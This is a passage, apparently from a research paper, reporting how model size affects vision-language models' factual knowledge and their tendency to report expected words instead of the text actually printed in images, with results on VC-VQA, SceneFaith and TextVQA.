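Increasing a model's size also helps more with missing knowledge than with the tendency to report expected words instead of printed ones. On VC-VQA's questions about facts linked to something in the picture, Qwen3.5 improved from 34.7% with 9 billion parameters to 57.8% with 122 billion. On SceneFaith, the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL returned the printed text about 61% of the time at all three sizes. From the smallest to the largest, the share of answers that gave the expected word instead rose from 19.5% to 32.4%, while other errors fell from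 18.3% to 6.4%.

Plausible errors are harder to catch. Someone who asks when a church was built can check the date in an encyclopedia, but someone told that a sign beside a leopard reads "leopard" has no reason to doubt it, and could find the error only by looking at the sign again. TextVQA would rarely expose a model that guesses text from its surroundings, because the text on most real signs is roughly what one would expect from the surroundings, and the guess is then marked correct.
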